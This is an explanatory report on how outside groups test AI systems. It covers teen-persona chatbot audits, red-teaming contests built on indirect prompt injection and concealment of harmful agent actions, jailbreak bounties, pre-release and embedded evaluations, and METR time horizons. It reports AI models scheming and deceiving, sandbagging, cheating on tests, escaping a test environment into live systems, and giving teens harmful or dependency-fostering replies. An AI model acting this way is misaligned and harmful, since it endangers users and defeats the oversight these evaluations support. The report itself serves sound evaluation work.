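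Full Fact's separate ten-week benchmark found less serious errors. No model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. Common mistakes included giving an outdated figure as current and describing a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Most people probably ask about such figures and rules more often than about war propaganda.

### Chatbots and teenagers

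Audits of child safety use personas more heavily. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds who discussed mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They used a fixed list of 20 prompts for each persona and recorded conversations of up to two hours. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of this material. ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

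The researchers then repeated the prompts through the API and collected 1,200 responses, about 20 per prompt. They classed 638 of them (53%) as harmful. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, gives a rate of 66% for the prompts about eating disorders. Of the harmful responses, 47% offered a personalised follow-up that encouraged the user to continue.

The recorded conversations show what the app gave to someone registered as 13, and the API runs make it unlikely that the harmful answers were flukes. But the 53% figure is a poor guide to how often a real teenager receives harmful advice, because it applies only to prompts written to elicit harmful answers, and to the API, which may lack some of the app's safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also campaigns for policy changes, and its own researchers decided which responses were harmful. The Associated Press's review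 of the conversations is therefore useful, but it did not cover the scoring of the 1,200 responses.

In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran a larger test. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections and study features, on 18 August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

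ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This looks like an improvement on the 2025 results, although the prompts and scoring were different. But ChatGPT failed to refer teenage users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute judged that it should have.

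*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account written for the institute, compares ChatGPT's answers before and after the mode's launch. Among prompts that clinicians had flagged as needing a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to an adult they trusted. OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks, so the new teen features did not necessarily cause these changes.

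OpenAI rejected the findings, and its objections are stronger on some points than on others.

- **Parental alerts.** Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler answers that alerts also failed well after that period. The institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. But those older accounts had also had plenty of time to finish linking, so the four alerts can't settle which explanation is right. Either way, a parent who has just linked an account may get no warning in the first few hours.
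- **Age prediction.** ChatGPT is supposed to detect teenagers who have registered as adults. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts that hinted at their age and eventually stated that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection meanwhile. The test was therefore too short to show that detection never works, though it does show that a self-declared 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version.
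- **Crisis referrals.** OpenAI says that its larger-scale data show hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 over the period of the study. Both sides could be right. The total could rise because more teenagers discussed a crisis, even while ChatGPT became less likely to name a hotline in response to any given message. The institute's repeated prompts are better evidence on that point, but OpenAI's data cover far more real conversations.

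The institute and OpenAI also disagreed about what the product is for, a dispute that more testing would not resolve. During study hours set by their parents, students could leave the tutoring mode by deleting a prefix from the prompt. The institute called this a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that the flexibility was deliberate.

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT acts like a companion, behavior OpenAI had promised to curb for teenagers. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT's answers in the conversations about friendship were no better after the launch than before. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said parents would not be able to tell how little had changed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

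Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, used the results to call for an adults-only ChatGPT. Its institute takes money from the technology industry, including the makers of some products it rates, but says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reports that contractors for Meta used fake teenage accounts to send high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a companionship service on which people chat with invented characters. The campaigners use the same persona method, but Meta is less disinterested because it competes with the companies it tests, and it can decide whether to publish what it finds.

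## What do red-teaming contests, bounties and flaw reports add?

Red-teaming contests and bounties set a goal, such as getting an AI agent to leak a patient's medical records, and pay whoever reaches it. Audits of consumer chatbots mostly use questions the auditors chose in advance. In an early public contest in August 2023, attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from several developers. Organisers have since added large cash prizes and shifted the targets from chatbots to agents.

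### How a contest works

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, then the largest of its kind. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times.

According to the contest page, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants did not know which model they were attacking, had to write every attack by hand, and had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended. AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes. The option to appeal mattered because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had helped fund the prizes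 and their models were among the targets.

The prizes totaled $171,800. Half went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and scenario, so a second success on the same combination earned nothing more from this half. Another $45,000 rewarded the number of successes, at a few dollars each. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, since an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless.

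The contest produced three failure rates that are easy to confuse. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues report 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts. The third rate is 100%, because every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The rate also depended on the kind of attack. Direct attempts to persuade the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when participants used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read during its work, such as an email or a web page.

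### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan has since concentrated on indirect attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest on these attacks between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

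For most scenarios, this round used a stricter definition of success, under which the agent had to take the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, but only about half of those also met the concealment requirement, which nearly halved the model's failure rate.

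The largest contest of 2026, by prize money, began in October. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it offered $300,000, paid by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In its report, Reflection AI calls the contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though the company was both a sponsor and a target. The security firm CrowdStrike ran a smaller contest, *Agents of Chaos*, in September, with $100,000 in prizes.

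More prize money has not necessarily brought more testers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can and will attack frontier models now that the targets are agents, because setting up an attack takes more technical skill. The best performer on the original site, by contrast, was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the skilled group is shrinking, a falling success rate could be partly due to weaker attackers. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results.

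### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Attackers can try many times, so a success rate of 0.5% or 1% per attempt can add up to a high chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a 1% rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

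| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A low attack success rate is still useful. An attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of success at a rate of 0.5%, compared with 8 at 8.5%, and the extra attempts give the developer more opportunities to notice the attack. But once attackers can make thousands of attempts, almost any rate above zero leads to the same main finding, that every model is vulnerable.

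Zou and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition by running 4,700 strong attacks from their contest on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Real contests violate both assumptions, as in the results for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across the 37 scenarios in the final results, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios (80%) would have produced at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but the model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others. An average rate overstates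 the danger in scenarios where the model is strong and understates it where the model is weak.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate therefore mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack, and someone who already has one needs only a few tries to succeed.

### Existence and frequency

A verified attack shows that a failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is, because participants are trying to cause it and choose the targets that pay best. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers could also read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that a real attacker usually wouldn't have.

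Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur. They are right about the second point, but "upper bound" is too strong because the rates average beginners with experts and include all the failed attempts that came before a good attack. A skilled attacker with a bigger reward than a share of $40,000 could succeed more often. Researchers would need a sample of normal use to estimate how often failures occur in it.

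Even the number of successful attacks can be misleading, because many of them may be the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but kept any text that differed by even one character. They later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain one attack repeated many times. Microsoft's contest *LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected 208,095 distinct attack prompts from 839 participants, but prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness.

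Contests are more useful for comparing models, since the participants, rules and scenarios are largely the same for each. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and found that most models had faced a similar number of attackers. They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Of all 2,679 attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests progress, although nobody had designed any of the attacks for the newer model.

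### What bounties pay for

Bounties usually stay open for much longer than contests, and the developer sets the target and judges the reports. The largest sums go to conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays a base of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical vulnerability in its software. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). Its maximum payment was $7,500, according to Quinn of the news site Digit.

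OpenAI's safety bounty accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. Engineers need to reproduce a fault before they can fix it, so the rule makes sense for them, but it excludes less reliable attacks that are still dangerous. An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The public programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some of these, such as jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

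Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. Accepted applicants get free access to the model and a set of harmful biological questions, and must get it to answer them in detail. Anthropic scores the answers on an internal scale, at its sole discretion. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. These terms keep dangerous techniques private, but outsiders can't count the successes or check the scoring.

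A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence of safety. In an early trial of the safeguards that this programme now tests, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. VentureBeat reported that none succeeded. If each person had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still have been as high as 1.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

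In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part and that four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for companies and published this as a customer success story. The safeguards had not necessarily become weaker, because more people had tried to break them and the two systems and sets of rules differed.

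The number of reports a company receives is also a poor measure of how many flaws its products have. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies struggling with so many poorly researched, AI-written reports that real vulnerabilities are harder to find. Those reports concern ordinary software, but people can generate bad reports about AI systems just as easily.

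### From flaw reports to shared records

Most people who find a flaw in an AI product are not taking part in a contest or bounty. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting system for them, based on how software companies handle security flaws. Researchers would file reports in a standard format and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

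That last part matters more for AI than for much ordinary software, because one attack can work on models from several developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could tag each report and send it to the organisations that subscribe to those tags. For example, Meta might follow reports about its Llama models, and a government agency might follow all those about cybersecurity.

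Gray Swan's contest used this kind of coordinated disclosure on a small scale. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American institutes the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all on a Qwen model, after checking that none worked on any closed model they tested.

Elsewhere, adoption has been partial. OpenAI and Anthropic now have permanent channels for reporting some safety flaws, but each company decides what counts. Anthropic's confidentiality terms also hinder sharing because a participant who finds a jailbreak affecting several companies' models needs Anthropic's permission to warn the others. *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes a dedicated reporting system for AI flaws. It notes that MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, recognises some machine-learning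 flaws, but that existing disclosure arrangements have no precedent for many others.

In June 2026, a single flaw report led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (working attack code). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. By then Anthropic had built a new safeguard that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

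Experts disagreed about whether the report described a jailbreak. The technology site Techzine reported that Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who said she was the only outside expert to have read it, told reporters it did not describe one. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the controls. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its most powerful models. There was no agreed scale for judging how serious the flaw was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of one, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has opened a HackerOne programme for similar reports.

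Public incident databases, unlike flaw reports, record real-world harm or near-harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They help people find out what kinds of harm have occurred and whether a similar case has happened before. But both rely heavily on news coverage, and journalists rarely hear about private or minor failures. The databases also do not record how often people used each system without trouble. A rise in entries could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

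## What do outside tests before a model's release find?

In a pre-release test, the developer gives an outside assessor access to a model while there is still time to strengthen a safeguard or postpone the launch. Contests and bounties mostly test products that people can already use. The version the developer shares and the length of access strongly affect what a pre-release assessor can find.

### What the developer hands over

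Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so assessors usually receive an early checkpoint. This gives them more time, but the released model may differ from the one they tested. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a warning from Apollo Research about an early version. In Apollo's tests, that version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic said it had since fixed a bug in that version, and it released a later one. Apollo caught a serious problem before release, but customers had to rely largely on Anthropic's word that the final model was better.

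Safeguards can hide what a model can do, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore let outside testers assess GPT-5's hacking and biology abilities both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what an attacker could gain by getting past them. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, which helps them notice sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI shared some of its own results with testers and, where necessary, agreed not to store their data.

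The outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. For biology, OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to work through dangerous scenarios of their own, using a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, though they were guessing about the novice. An uplift trial is more direct because it compares how well people do with and without a model's help. Anthropic included an uplift trial on virology protocols in its own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

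SecureBio tests whether models can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. On its Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in spring 2025. A year later, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could give this kind of help "above expert level", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is worrying, but troubleshooting is only part of making a pathogen, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and some manual skill.

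### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of how well models work on their own. METR first pays people to do its test tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

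METR then turns the model into an agent by connecting it to software that provides tools and manages its steps. METR tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks before moving to the main set. The agent attempts each main task six times, for about 1,000 runs. Programs score the results, and people review any runs that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It is a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

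p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives one half. If a model has a two-hour horizon and b is 1, its predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be half an hour in this example.

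The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

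METR's human testers also have little background on each task. Someone who already knows a project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean an agent can do an experienced employee's full day of work.

### The newest figures and their weak points

| Model or group | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
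| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| Best public models, on a new set of harder tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The three rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks along the way.

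METR had to change its test tasks because models were becoming too capable for them. METR (2026) expanded the set in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR tested during a limited period in March. METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that set unreliable. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it would not endorse any figure because the model had cheated.

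The human times are another source of error. METR's original analysis treats each one as exact and leaves out failed attempts, although a task that some professionals fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, which raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

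Equal jumps on the chart don't represent equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, METR's curve exaggerates early progress relative to later progress.

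The more practical objection is that real work is messier than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that by September 2026 METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's estimate from its own staff's use of its models. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of benchmark scores, so METR did not measure it, and the exact ratio deserves little weight. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

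In its November update, METR tried to cover some of that messier work. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

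An earlier pre-release test found a similar weakness in judgement. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test them, according to *METR*, an online summary of the work. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

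### What the government institutes have published

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though they were becoming harder to find. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

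AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

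GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

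Twelve successes out of twelve still fit a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. It is harder to say how the models would do against other networks, since this is a single range. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what they can do and not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. And it published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public learned of the result too late for it to affect the launch. (AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after an accident it reported in August and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.)

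Testers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can remove the safeguards themselves and know they have the same model as everyone else. But they test the model after release, when nobody can recall the copies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's three reports on tests of this kind, which covered DeepSeek and Qwen models. In the last report, from June 2025, METR found that the best DeepSeek models were about as good at working autonomously as the leading models of late 2024.

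AISI has measured the same kind of gap for hacking. Through most of 2025, open-weight models performed like closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If that lag holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model will be available in an open-weight model, without any safeguards, about half a year later.

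In the United States, CAISI published one of its most detailed evaluations in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

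CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out. But anyone can download the DeepSeek models and check CAISI's results. The jailbreak figures matter less than they would for a closed model, because a determined user could retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe?

In April 2026 a pre-release test by AISI led to a dispute about what such tests are for. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities, from the general public. But OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests except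 from users it had vetted.

AISI also attacked those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but AISI could not test the final version properly, so it could not confirm that the fix worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no law required it to wait.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argued that this left the public relying on a company "grading its own homework". He objected that the best-placed outside tester could not check the new safeguards, and that OpenAI was free to ignore the tester's advice in any case. He accepted that the safeguards might hold, and did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He thought no developer, including Anthropic, should make the final decision on releasing such a model.

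OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. It also had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. In 2025, OpenAI had described outside assessments as evidence to consider alongside its internal work, which leaves the decision with the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was sceptical of Anthropic's more restrictive approach. Talking about Mythos that week, he said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few.

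OpenAI's answer is weaker than it first appears, because blocking every verified jailbreak shows only that the safeguards stop known attacks, and AISI had needed just six hours to find a new one. It would have been far better evidence if the same team had also tried to break the final version. Hashim's broader argument is harder to settle, because someone would need the power to stop a release, and he did not say who. AISI is not an obvious candidate. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

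That weakness became more obvious in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. METR, a private American nonprofit, published its own report on Opus 5.5 on launch day, so it apparently got access before AISI, which is part of an allied government.

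### How much time do testers get?

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, the day the model came out. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple agent set-ups, and that the model might do better with more effort from testers. Rushed tests usually underestimate a model's abilities, because testers have less time to find the set-up that brings out its best performance.

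A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. The runs should need only about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check for cheating. For an unreleased model, METR also has to arrange secure access and deal with faults in unfamiliar software. If a developer shares a model a few days before launch, METR can't finish in time.

The terms for testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in autumn 2026 were better in some ways. METR (2026) wrote down its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It used the model through an API, received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher at Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

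However, METR had extra time only with an early snapshot, the same problem as in Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information and had clearer terms. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered to METR's findings.

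## What do assessors find inside AI companies?

Testing a model just before release is too late for some risks, because developers use new models for their own coding and research well before the public can use them. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their closed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

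Apollo gives two more reasons for working inside companies. Risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when a model misbehaves. Models may also be able to tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in this argument, but the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the argument.

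*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, adds practical reasons for assessors to work on site. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the constantly changing original. Remote access also means sending credentials over the internet, where someone could steal them. A visitor using a company laptop in a company office is easier to secure. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept inspectors on their premises.

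Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting assessors in. Assessors may overhear things unrelated to their assignment, and supporting them takes up engineers' and lawyers' time. While assessments remain voluntary, they can also embarrass the companies that take part but not those that refuse. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits clearly outweigh these drawbacks, and that some embarrassment is unavoidable for the assessments to be worth anything.

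The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned two days on site and stayed for six. To review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. Even on site, they depended on the records OpenAI had kept. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

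### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, is the broadest study of this kind so far. It presents the results of METR's first company-wide exercise, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR could read the raw chain of thought of the companies' most capable internal models, and each company answered a detailed questionnaire about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

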